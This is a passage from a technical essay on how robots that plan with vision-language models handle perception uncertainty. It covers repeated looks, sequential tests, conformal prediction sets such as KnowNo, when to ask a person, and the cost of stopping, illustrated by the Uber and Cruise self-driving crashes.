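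This is correct only if the VLM's errors on the three images are independent given the door's true state. If the VLM mistakes a shadow for an open door in the first image, and the shadow is still there in the other two, the second and third scores add no information and the probability should stay at 0.8.

The sum also assumes that each score reflects only evidence from the image. Suppose 80% of the cupboards in a home are open, and a calibrated module answers 0.8 whenever the picture is too dark to tell. Three dark pictures would raise the belief that a cupboard is open to 0.985, although they provide no evidence about it. To prevent this, the system can start from the base rate of 0.8 and subtract the base rate's log-odds from each score's log-odds before adding it. The three dark pictures then add zero, and the belief stays at 0.8.

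Repeated updating can make a belief less accurate when the scores are overconfident. *Language as a Sensor* (2026) combined camera observations with language models' estimates of where an object was. When the robot saw the object along the way, the camera alone ended at −0.60 on a measure where higher is better. Adding estimates from three foundation-model methods lowered this to between −1.85 and −6.22. Once the belief had settled confidently on the wrong region, it did not recover.

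### Views that repeat the same mistake

In *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues (2026) measured how often a VLM repeats its mistakes. They drove the four-legged robot Spot away from each of eight viewpoints and back six times. On each return, Qwen3-VL-8B judged whether a chair, stool or traffic cone was there, and a person could see the object every time. Of 40 pairs of consecutive verdicts, 36 agreed, compared with about 20 expected if the visits had been independent. The model missed the object on 87% of visits that followed a miss, but on only 6% of those that followed a detection. The team chose the viewpoints deliberately, so these rates may not be typical.

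They then removed the objects and repeated the visits. At all three chair viewpoints, the robot recorded six misses in a row whether the chair was there or not. No rule that uses only these verdicts can distinguish the two cases. With one standard kind of update, a 95% belief that the chair was there fell to 3% in both.

Changing the view or the question did not solve the problem. When only views at least half a metre or 20 degrees apart were counted, the system still gave up on the chair in all 18 sequences where it was present. Rewording the question without changing its meaning corrected none of these failures. In an earlier test with a wider range of views, asking about a broader category, such as "the chair" instead of "the blue office chair", corrected 11 of 21 misses, but the VLM then accepted a different chair. Shrote and colleagues conclude that the robot should stop driving to the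 remembered spot but should not record the chair as gone.

A system can also give less weight to views from nearby positions. Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, treat a new view as independent with a probability that rises from 0 at the previous position to 1 at three metres. Otherwise, it counts as a repeat and changes nothing. If the belief is 0.80 and a second view also scores 0.80, the result depends on how far the robot has moved:

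| Distance from the first view | Belief after the second view |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.80 |
| 1.5 m | 0.87 |
| 3 m or more | 0.94 |

This makes moving to a new viewpoint more attractive than looking again from the same one. In a simulated search for two signs among two decoys, a planner with a more flexible version of this model was right about 93% of the signs it reported, compared with 54% for a planner that treated every view as independent. Velez and colleagues attribute the difference to the second planner's overconfidence, but that planner also used a coarser map. With one sign, the two planners were about equally accurate. In a search for four doors, the planner that ignored correlation reported fewer false doors but missed more real ones. The evidence for modelling correlation is therefore mixed, at least when the robot takes only a few views.

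### RoVLaP's convergence result

Azran and colleagues prove that after some number T of images of an unchanging scene, any conformant plan for RoVLaP's set of likely states also works from the true state. The result requires the VLM to be weakly calibrated, with a margin of at least γ for every image and every fact. The VLM must also give an answer other than "null" about each fact in at least a fraction ρ of the images.

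The proof has three steps:

1. The right answer always gets a probability of at least (1 + γ)/2, so each usable image adds at least C = ln((1 + γ)/(1 − γ)) to the log-odds of the truth.
2. After T images, each fact has gained at least ρTC. If the belief started at 0.5, its remaining error is at most e^(−ρTC).
3. Once the errors of all n facts add up to less than θ, the true state must be in the set, by the theorem described earlier.

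This happens when

$$T > \frac{\ln(n/\theta)}{\rho\,C}$$

For the five mug facts, with θ = 0.8, γ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, three images are enough. With γ = 0.1, it takes 19 images.

The first condition is much stronger than it looks, because it rules out even a single wrong answer. The paper's own example of a radio mistaken for a held book violates it, because the wrong answer is more probable than the right one. If the robot keeps looking from the same angle and the VLM keeps scoring "holding book" at 0.8, three images raise the belief in that wrong answer to 0.985, and more images raise it further.

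Azran and colleagues write that the VLM only needs to be "persistently better than a random guess on visible fluents". Being right more often than not isn't enough. Suppose a VLM gives the right answer 70% of the time, assigning it a probability of 0.60, and the wrong answer 30% of the time, assigning it 0.95. An average image then changes the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.7 × 0.41 − 0.3 × 2.94 = −0.60, so the belief converges on the wrong answer. The theorem doesn't require every answer to be right, though. With independent images, it would be enough for the average contribution to favour the truth. That would allow for occasional mistakes, like the one about the radio, but not for mistakes that recur in every view.

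A single "null" also violates the condition as written, because its recorded value of 0.5 gives the right and wrong answers equal probability. The proof avoids this by counting only images in which the fact is "visible", meaning only that the VLM's most likely answer was not "null". A bowl inside a closed cabinet counts as visible if the VLM confidently places it on the table. The condition should therefore apply to every answer other than "null", including answers about things the camera can't see.

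The formula for T is also too optimistic. The proof assumes that a fact visible in a share ρ of images is visible at least ρT times in any T images, which is true only as a long-run average. If a fact has an independent 50% chance of being visible in each image, there is a 50% chance that three images contain fewer than two usable views of it. The result also guarantees only that a plan found for the set will work, and such a plan may not exist.

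Repeated images may still help in practice. But RoVLaP uses whatever images it gets while carrying out its plan, rather than choosing views to make the conditions hold. The paper leaves active sensing to future work.

### Looking until the score passes

Suppose a robot looks into the mug again and again until the VLM scores "clean" above the threshold. If a dirty mug passes 5% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in ten looks is

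$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Without a limit on the number of looks, every dirty mug would eventually pass. The mistake is to keep only the score that passed and ignore the failures before it. With a limit of three looks, as in the planner by Wu and Yu, a dirty mug still has a 14% chance of passing if the system judges each image separately.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a sound way to decide when to stop in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. It keeps a running total of the evidence from every observation and sets two stopping limits in advance. Each observation adds the logarithm of how much more likely it is if the mug is clean than if it is dirty. If α is the acceptable chance of passing a dirty mug and β that of rejecting a clean one, the limits are approximately

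$$\text{accept at } \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{reject at } \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

Suppose a VLM answers "clean" for 80% of clean mugs and 20% of dirty ones. Each "clean" adds 1.39 to the total, and each "dirty" subtracts 1.39. With α and β both at 5%, the limits are 2.94 and −2.94, so the robot stops when one answer leads the other by three. It takes 4.8 looks on average and accepts 1.5% of dirty mugs as clean. If it instead took up to ten looks and stopped at the first "clean", it would accept 89% of dirty mugs as clean.

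Wald's limits control the error rate only if the looks are independent. If the VLM gives the same answer to the same mug every time, the robot stops after three looks and passes 20% of dirty mugs, the same share as after one look. The test also doesn't account for the time a look takes or the harm a mistake does. A designer can derive α and β by weighing one against the other, and should also cap the number of looks in case the answers keep alternating.

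### Planning to reach a better view

The remedy for a repeated mistake is usually a different view, but the system has to know which views are better. Lamanna, Faridghasemnia and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Act for Perceiving in Partially Unknown Environments*, have the robot learn this from experience. To learn where it can tell whether a mug is full, the robot proceeds as follows:

1. It asks a person to fill or empty the mug, so that it knows the right answer.
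2. It photographs the mug from many distances and angles, and records how much probability its network gives to the right answer each time.
3. It groups similar viewpoints and keeps the groups whose average is above a threshold.
4. It adds an "observe" action to the planning domain for these viewpoints. The action's precondition is being at such a viewpoint, and its effect is that the robot knows whether the mug is full.

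An ordinary planner can then work out how to get there, for example by turning on the light and moving the camera above the mug. The "observe" actions resemble those in three-valued planning, except that the robot learns their preconditions instead of getting them from a designer. The method also avoids the mistake of looking again until a score passes, because it rates each viewpoint by how well the network performed there when the answer was known, rather than by its current confidence score.

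Lamanna and colleagues first tested the method on six sets of photographs that they had randomly darkened, blurred or partly covered. Planning to undo these changes before classifying improved accuracy by at least 10% on five of the sets. They also ran it on Pepper, a humanoid robot, with 200 training photographs for each property. For five of the six properties, including whether a mug was filled, the property was visible from every viewpoint the robot selected. For the sixth, whether a laptop was on, it was visible from 61% of them. The robot also overlooked many good viewpoints, finding only 18% of them for a large bowl. This makes the robot drive more than necessary but doesn't cause false readings.

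After an "observe" action, however, the planner treats the fact as known. With the threshold of 0.8 used on Pepper, the network could still give the wrong answer a probability of 0.2 on average, and the planner would not account for this. Training also requires someone willing to fill and empty the mug.

*Hybrid Task Planning Grounded in Belief* (Takahashi, Lanighan and Grupen, 2017) describes a robot that combines several looks before its symbolic planner receives a fact. The robot had to copy a stack of two cubes with markings on their faces, and it could see some of the markings only by handling the cubes. It could drive around a cube, lift it, flip it or push it, and it chose the action expected to reduce its uncertainty most. When its belief that a cube had a required marking exceeded 0.9, it passed this to the planner as a fact.

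The extra looks mattered because only one of the three available cubes could go on top, and the same cube could also serve as the base. If the robot had planned from its most likely interpretation after the first observation, the plan would have used only this cube, and the copy would have failed. In eight of ten runs, the robot identified the cubes and found a plan. The other two failed because actions had unexpected outcomes. As with Pepper, the system does not pass its uncertainty on to the planner.

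Each physical action took 38.8 seconds on average, while choosing the next one took 0.26 seconds when the robot planned one action ahead and 3.7 seconds when it planned two. For this robot, planning two actions ahead is worth the extra time if it saves about one physical action in eleven.

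## Prediction sets and asking a person

When another look won't settle a fact, the robot can ask a person. A robot that asks about everything is of little use, so the system needs a rule for when to ask. Many robotics researchers base that rule on conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of answers, called a prediction set, that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

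### From 400 examples to a cut-off

Suppose someone tells the robot to put the mug away, there are several mugs, and a language model gives each possible next step a confidence score. The designer accepts a 15% chance that the set misses the right answer and has 400 examples with known right answers. The method has four steps:

1. For each example, subtract the score of the right answer from 1. The result is the nonconformity score, which is high when the model had little confidence in the right answer.
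2. Sort the 400 nonconformity scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 341st as the cut-off, because 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, rounded up.
4. For a new task, keep every answer whose nonconformity score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the 341st score is 0.70, the set contains every answer with a confidence of at least 0.30. If the confidences are 0.55 for the blue mug, 0.35 for the white one and 0.10 for the glass one, the set contains the blue and white mugs. If the blue mug's confidence is 0.80, the set contains only the blue mug.

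For K examples and an allowed error of ε, the rank of the cut-off is ⌈(K + 1)(1 − ε)⌉. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof based on symmetry. With 400 examples and an allowed error of 15%, the cut-off has rank 341. If the new task comes from the same source as the examples, its nonconformity score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest 341 with probability 341/401, or just over 85%. The proof doesn't require the confidence scores to be calibrated or even sensible, but a poor model gets a looser cut-off and larger sets. Stricter guarantees need more examples, at least 19 for a 5% error and 99 for 1%. With fewer, the method has to keep every answer.

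The same procedure works for facts. With a cut-off at a confidence of 0.30, a score of 0.90 for "cupboard open" leaves only "true", while a score of 0.60 leaves both "true" and "false". This gives the planner three values, known true, known false and unknown, but labelled data, rather than the designer, determine the margin. If the cut-off is above 0.5, a set can also be empty, which the system should treat as doubt. When every fact's set contains the right value, the true state is among the states the sets allow, so any conformant plan for those states works from the true one, as Azran and colleagues point out for their own sets.

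### An average over tasks

The guarantee is an average over new tasks and over the calibration examples the engineers might have collected. With a particular batch of 400 examples, the true coverage, meaning the share of new tasks whose set contains the right answer, can be above or below that average. The distribution that Lindemann and colleagues give implies that it will be between about 81% and 88% for 95% of such batches.

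The average can also hide large differences between tasks. If 80% of kitchens are bright, coverage could be 95% in the bright ones and 45% in the dim ones, and the guarantee of 85% would still hold. No method can guarantee 85% for each image without further assumptions. If the robot moves to a home with more dim kitchens than the calibration examples had, the guarantee no longer applies.

### KnowNo

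*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. Its system, KnowNo, acts if one option remains and otherwise asks for help. In one example, a person asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one.

The language model first writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the probabilities of the letters A to E serve as confidence scores. Comparing letters avoids a bias against steps that take more words to describe. If the prediction set has one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot shows the options to a person, who picks the right one or halts the robot if none is right.

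Ren and colleagues wanted 99% certainty that the guarantee would hold for the batch of examples they had collected, which requires a stricter cut-off. For a 15% error rate and 400 examples, the cut-off is about the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st. Labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks.

The guarantee covers all tasks together, including those where a person helped. Suppose a robot with a target of 85% asks for help in 70 of 100 tasks, always with the right option on the list, and acts alone in the other 30 but gets 15 of them wrong. It has met its target, although half of its unaided decisions were wrong. A designer who mainly wants to know when the robot can be left alone should count the unaided decisions separately.

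### One cut-off for several steps

The basic method doesn't cover a task with several steps, because what the robot sees at the third step depends on what it did at the first two. KnowNo solves this by treating a whole task as one example and giving it the score of its worst step. If the model's confidence in the right option was 0.90, 0.40 and 0.80 at the three steps, the task's score is 0.40.

The system computes the cut-off from these worst scores and applies it at every step. The right options are all in their sets exactly when the lowest of their scores passes the cut-off, so 85% coverage applies to the whole sequence. The robot's influence on later steps doesn't invalidate this coverage, because as long as every set so far has contained the right option, the robot has acted correctly, with help if needed, and is in the kind of situation that the calibration examples cover. Guaranteeing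 each step separately would require 97% coverage per step to keep the total error over five steps to 15%.

Later systems still use the worst-step method. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extends it to teams of robots that choose their actions in turn. When a robot is unsure, the team can try a different order before asking a person. *CoFineLLM* (2025) finetunes the language model for use with conformal prediction.

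### Results on real robots

In the main multi-step test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's preferences. The language model knew only some of them. The target success rate was 75%. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds up the model's raw confidences until the total passes a threshold. Ren and colleagues adjusted this threshold so that both methods would plan equally well.

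| Method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with help | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| no help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo succeeded in 37 of 50 trials, which is very close to its target, though the result is compatible with a true success rate of about 60% to 85%. Help nearly doubled the success rate, but the robot asked for it in all but four trials. At least nine of the thirteen failures therefore happened in trials where the robot had asked for help.

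In a second test, a mobile robot in an office kitchen had a target of choosing an acceptable plan in 85% of trials. It did so in 87% but completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan, not its execution. When the team replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which had a strong bias towards options D and E, the robot still chose an acceptable plan in 87% of trials, but it needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

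The most important limitation for the mug task, which Ren and colleagues acknowledge, is that the guarantee assumes the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly. KnowNo can detect that "the mug" is ambiguous, but if the perception module reports a dirty mug as clean, the prediction sets do not reflect the error. Wang and colleagues make the same assumption about known objects.

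### Five facts at 95%

A designer could try to close this gap by giving each of the mug's five facts its own prediction set with 95% coverage. Each set may miss the right value 5% of the time, so the union bound guarantees only 75% coverage for all five together. If the misses are independent, the guarantee rises to about 77%.

One remedy is to require 99% for each fact, which takes at least 99 labelled examples per predicate and makes the sets larger. Another is to apply KnowNo's method to facts instead of steps. For each calibration scene, the engineer records only the highest nonconformity score among the five facts. With 400 scenes and an allowed error of 5%, the 381st lowest of these scores becomes the cut-off for all five facts, and the sets are then all correct in at least 95% of new scenes. This holds however the errors depend on each other, because the calibration scenes include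 kitchens where dim light causes errors in several facts at once. The hardest predicate determines the cut-off, however, so if "clean" is much harder to judge than "open", the robot will also ask about doors it can see clearly.

### Perception errors inside the guarantee

In *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2025) do something similar for a vehicle that builds a map as it drives. The map divides the ground into cells, each with probabilities for "tree", "car", "truck", "person" and "free". The vehicle must stay 4 metres from a person but only half a metre from a tree. For each of 50 calibration environments, the team recorded the map's worst error over all cells and times along ten routes. The planner assumes that each cell has whichever label in its prediction set requires the most distance. If that leaves no route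 to the goal, the vehicle explores until the sets shrink.

In 61 simulated test environments with a target of 90%, the results were:

| Labels the planner uses | All labels covered | Missions completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| calibrated prediction sets | 90% | 97% |
| sets built from the raw probabilities | 42% | 77% |
| most likely label only | 10% | 66% |

Many of the failures involved a person partly hidden by trees. The vehicle drove too close because the most likely label was "tree", but the calibrated set also contained "person". Planning with the calibrated sets was more cautious and made the routes almost 50% longer than those based on the most likely label.

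When the team moved the trees and changed the light from midday to dusk and dawn, coverage fell from 90% to 80%. The guarantee also excludes objects the sensor misses altogether. A glass on the shelf that the detector never reports has no label, so no prediction set can include it. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) addresses this problem with guarantees that cover the number of objects as well as their position and class.

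A single cut-off for all situations is too cautious where perception is good. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, divide the possible states into regions and compute a separate bound on the perception error for each. For example, camera images blur at high speed, so fast and slow driving can have different bounds. Each region's bound is computed from the largest error in that region during each calibration run. The failure probabilities allowed for the regions add up to the total allowed for the run, so by the union bound all the bounds hold for the whole run with at least the chosen probability.

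This needs far less data than a separate guarantee for every time step. If a run has 100 time steps and the total error allowed is 5%, each step is allowed only 0.05%, and calibration takes at least 1,999 runs. Five regions with 1% each need 99 runs. A single bound on the largest error anywhere needs only 19, but that bound must be wide enough for the worst region. Suppose a robot misjudges the position of a cupboard door by up to 10 centimetres from across the room but by only 2 centimetres from nearby. With a single bound, it must allow for 10 centimetres even when it is close enough to put the mug inside.

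Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, refine the method by dividing the total error unequally. They accept more risk where perception is poor, which tightens the widest bounds, and less where it is good, which widens the bounds there only slightly. A verification program then computes every state the vehicle could reach if its perception errors stay within the bounds. For a simulated car on a hill and a small racing car, these sets of states were considerably smaller than with bounds that vary over time. Both papers deal with measured quantities such as position and need a mathematical model of how the vehicle moves. For true-or-false facts, nearby and distant views could serve as regions, but the engineer would have to choose the regions using separate data from those used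 to set the cut-offs.

*Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2025) describes a small network trained to choose the safety margin at each point of a route. In simulations with obstacles that the sensors missed or only partly detected, a planner using these margins reached the goal in 91.5% of trials, with routes 4.5% longer than those of a planner without margins. With a fixed conformal margin, the planner reached the goal in 87.8% of trials, and its routes were 12.2% longer than those planned without margins.

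### Scoring perception and plan separately

Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, use conformal prediction to produce two scores. One is for what the model sees and the other is for the plan it writes, because the remedies differ. A second look can help with a hidden pedestrian but not with a plan that ignores a red light. The main tests are driving tasks, with the VLM LLaVA-1.5-7B as both perception module and planner, and the system works like this:

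1. It computes a perception score for the image. If the score is below 0.7, it turns the camera, switches to another one or waits briefly, and then tries again.
2. The model writes a plan and judges whether it follows ten traffic rules, such as waiting for pedestrians.
3. The system turns the model's confidence in "yes" into a plan score. If this is below 0.7, it doesn't execute the plan.

To calibrate the plan score, the team translated 400 plans into a formal model and had a verification program check them against the rules. That check is too slow to run while driving.

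In 50 test scenes, 4 plans broke a rule, and all 4 scored below 0.7. Violations therefore fell from 8% to zero among the plans the system would execute. But at most 46 plans were left, and zero violations in 46 plans is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3%. With fewer plans left, this upper limit is higher.

Bhatt and colleagues don't report how many good plans the system refused, which matters because a system that refuses everything also has no violations. The average plan score limits how many there could be. It was 0.955, so the 50 scores fell short of 1 by a total of 2.25. Each refused plan falls short by more than 0.3, so at most seven were refused, and at most three of those were good. Refusing seven plans at random would almost never catch all four bad ones. This assumes that the average covers the same 50 plans, which is uncertain because the same table gives a compliance rate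 of 0.959, and four violations in 50 plans would make it 0.92. If it does, the plan score separated good plans from bad ones very well in this test. Finetuning had already produced most of the safety gain by raising compliance from 0.316 to 0.959.

The theory behind the plan score is weaker. The calibration uses only plans that follow the rules, so it measures the model's confidence in good plans but can't show how often a high-confidence plan is good. Suppose the model gives every plan, good or bad, a confidence of 0.9. Every calibration plan then has a nonconformity score of 0.1. The plan score is the share of these scores that lie below the new plan's confidence. Since 0.1 is below 0.9, every new plan gets a perfect score of 1, including one that runs a red light.

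### Choosing the error level after seeing the image

The perception score has a different problem. Standard conformal prediction fixes the allowed error first and then finds the set, whereas Bhatt and colleagues start from a set of one label and then find the error level. For each image, they set the cut-off just high enough to exclude the second most likely label and look up the error level for that cut-off. They then treat 1 minus this level as a lower bound on the probability that the remaining label is right. But as *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) points out, the classical guarantee only covers levels that don't depend on the data, and this level depends on the image.

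A made-up example shows how the perception score can be too high. Of 100 calibration objects, 90 are easy, and their right label gets a confidence of 0.98. For the other 10, which are hard, one label gets 0.52 and another gets 0.45, and each is right half the time. On a new hard object, the second label gets 0.45. At least 95 of the calibration objects had a higher confidence than that for their right label, so the perception score is at least 0.95 and the robot doesn't look again. The score is this high because most of the calibration objects are easy, but the top label's true chance of being right is only 0.50. Even the average score over all 100 objects is too high, at 0.995 or more, since the top label is right for only 95 of them.

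The rule "look again below 0.7" can still be sound if the threshold is fixed in advance. Apart from ties, an image scores at least 0.7 when its second label falls outside the ordinary prediction set for a 30% error level. The rule is therefore nearly the same as KnowNo's at that error level. Under the ordinary guarantee, the robot accepts a wrong label at the first look for at most 30% of all objects. The guarantee doesn't apply to any particular image, and it no longer holds if the robot keeps looking until a score passes.

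In a simulator, the top label was right 63% of the time with a threshold of 0.5, 84% with 0.7, and 95% with 0.9. These percentages match 12, 16 and 18 correct labels out of 19. If the sample was that small, the true accuracy at 0.7 could be as low as 60%. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 also tripled the number of extra looks, from 1.2 to 3.6 per scene.

Bhatt and colleagues calibrate in simulation and argue that the guarantee also holds on real roads because a plot shows similar confidence scores in both settings. But the plot contains only the scores of correct predictions, so a module that is right 95% of the time in the simulator and 70% on the road could produce the same plot.

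Recent statistical work offers a repair for designers who do need a level for each image. It replaces ranks with e-values, which are numbers that average at most 1 for the right answer. A simple e-value divides an answer's nonconformity score s by the average of all the scores, including its own:

$$e = \frac{s}{\frac{1}{K+1}\left(s_1 + \dots + s_K + s\right)}$$

The system can exclude an answer at error level α if the answer's e-value is at least 1/α. Suppose the 400 calibration scores average 0.10 and "cupboard open" has a confidence of 0.90. The alternative, "closed", has a nonconformity score of 0.90 and an e-value of 8.8, so the system can exclude "closed" and accept "open" at an error level of about 11%.

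The system may choose this error level after seeing the image. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) and *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) both rely on this property, which ordinary conformal prediction lacks. An error at level α counts as 1/α, and the guarantee is that the average count over all cases is at most 1. An error at the 5% level therefore counts six times as much as one at the 30% level. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) is closest to what Bhatt and colleagues need, because it fixes the set size and sets the error level accordingly.

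This repair's guarantee applies to the average level over many cases, and a claim about the level of one case needs further assumptions. The repair is also cautious. In the example, even an image that leaves no doubt can't get a level below about 10%. A different nonconformity score could do better, but nobody seems to have tested the approach on facts for a planner.

Sundarsingh and colleagues suggest that if exploring doesn't help, the vehicle could lower its required success rate until it finds a route, much as RoVLaP lowers its threshold. The lowered rate would depend on the map, so the ordinary guarantee would not cover it.

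### When asking pays

A prediction set doesn't account for the effort of answering a question or how bad a mistake would be. KnowNo asks whenever two options remain, both when one of two bowls could start a fire and when two shelves are equally good. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) tests two policies on robots that have to find an object someone has described. One builds a prediction set and has the robot confirm candidates until it finds the right one, while the other weighs the information each action provides against the effort it takes. The number of questions also depends on how the robot asks. If three mugs have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, confirming them one by one takes 1.7 questions on average, but "Which mug?" takes one.

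In the original mug plan, as before, success earns 10 points, failure loses 40 and asking a question loses 1. If one question covers all five facts and the person is always right, asking is worth 6.76 − 1 ≈ 5.8 points on average. The best sequence of looks was worth 3.2, so the robot should ask.

### If the person is wrong or slow

Ren and colleagues assume that the person always helps faithfully, and they leave human error to future work. This assumption is reasonable when the robot asks "Which mug do you mean?", since nobody knows that better than the person who gave the instruction. When the robot asks "Is the mug clean?", the answer is more like another sensor reading, because the person may not have looked inside or may say yes to get the robot moving.

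Suppose the person gives the right answer with probability r, whatever the truth is. Asking is then worth

$$p\,r\,G - (1-p)(1-r)\,L - q$$

where p is the plan success probability, G the gain, L the loss and q the cost of the question. For the mug plan, with p = 0.676:

| Person is right | Value of asking |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5.8 |
| 95% | 4.8 |
| 90% | 3.8 |
| 80% | 1.8 |
| 70% | −0.2 |

Asking a person is better than the best sequence of looks if the person is right at least 87% of the time, and better than leaving the mug alone if they are right at least 71% of the time.

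The system can also treat the person's answer as evidence instead of as the truth. An answer from someone who is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds by 19. If the camera gives "cupboard open" a probability of 0.02 and the person says it is open, the probability rises to 0.28, so the system should check again before trying to put a mug inside.

Human error also weakens KnowNo's guarantee. If the sorting task has three steps and the robot asks for help at 58% of them, it asks 1.7 questions per trial on average. With a 5% chance of a wrong answer to each question, up to 9% of trials contain one, and the guaranteed success rate falls from 75% to about 66%. Even a correct answer can break the proof for tasks with several steps, because when several options are acceptable, the proof requires the person to choose the one that the model ranked highest. Ren and colleagues therefore show the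 options in ranked order and ask people to choose the first acceptable one, but someone who prefers Sprite may choose it even if the model ranked Coke first.

If each minute of waiting subtracts half a point and the person is always right, asking about the original plan is better than looking as long as the answer comes within about five minutes. For the four-step plan, which is worth 4.2 points without any help, asking is better if the answer comes within about seven minutes. The system should therefore estimate the wait before it asks, which will be longer when one person looks after many robots. The facts can also change during a long wait, so the robot should then check that the cupboard is still open before it relies on the answer.

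## What happens when the system stops

The earlier calculations gave refusing to act a value of zero, which assumes that a robot does no harm by doing nothing. That assumption is reasonable for a mug on a counter. But a robot that stops while carrying a pan of hot oil is still holding the pan, and someone may walk into it.

### Stopping has a price

Let S be the loss from stopping. Acting is better than stopping if pG − (1 − p)L is greater than −S, which gives

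$$p > \frac{L - S}{G + L}$$

With G = 10, L = 40 and S = 0, the threshold is 0.8, as earlier. If stopping loses 20 points, the threshold falls to 0.4. If stopping loses 40 points or more, the robot should carry on no matter how doubtful the plan is.

S depends on when the robot stops. Refusing before the first step leaves the kitchen as it was, while a pause midway leaves a job half done. The robot may also be able to move to a safe state, such as having the pan back on the hob, but that takes further actions, which can fail too. Suppose the robot is carrying the pan to the table when its confidence that there is a heatproof mat drops to 0.70:

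| Option | Average value |
|---|---|
| carry on to the table | 0.70 × 10 − 0.30 × 40 = −5 |
| stand still with the pan | −20 |
| return to the hob, which works with probability 0.95 | −0.05 × 40 = −2 |

A system that froze whenever its confidence fell below 0.8 would choose the worst of these options. Returning to the hob is best only while the probability of doing so successfully is above 0.875. If steam on the lens caused the doubt about the mat, it probably also affects the "hob clear" estimate, so going back may be no safer than continuing.

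### Safe states on the road

Investigators and regulators have documented what happened when some self-driving cars hesitated or stopped. These cars use learned perception, but their planners choose paths and speeds instead of searching through symbolic actions. The cases therefore provide field evidence about refusing to act, but not about PDDL.

The self-driving industry calls its safe state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the standard behind the term only describes a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk need not be minimal. A 2018 Arizona executive order calls for the car to reach this condition when its driving system fails. But in both crashes described below, investigators found no sensor or software failure. The software ran as designed on a wrong reading of the scene, so a safe stop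 triggered only by a fault would not have started.

### Waiting before braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had registered in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

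| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown | alternately still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's path |
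| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

Every time the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions and went back to treating it as standing still or travelling along its lane. The software also had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It should have kept using the object's past movement to predict its path even when the label was uncertain, because a person crossing a road is in danger whatever the label.

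The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed the car to hold back emergency braking for one second, because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the operator in the driver's seat time to take over. The operator received no alert when the delay began. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video, and looked up only about a second before impact.

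The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was designed not to brake hard if braking could only soften a collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

The car was about 22 metres away when the delay began. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once, within Uber's limits on braking force and how quickly it could build up, would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph, and to a little over 20 mph with the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash. So the delay probably made the impact worse, while the poor path prediction left the car unable to avoid the collision. In Uber's own simulation, revised software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The revision changed several things at once, so the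 simulation can't isolate the effect of the labels.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The delay is still a warning for anyone designing a refusal rule, because Uber's engineers required confidence for braking and made driving on the default, even though driving on can kill someone. They later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although by then they were testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45.

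### Pulling over after a collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but ran over her before stopping. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the federal regulator, explains that after a collision the software would either pull the car out of traffic or keep it where it was, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. The software misclassified this impact as a side collision, so the car began to pull over with the woman still under it.

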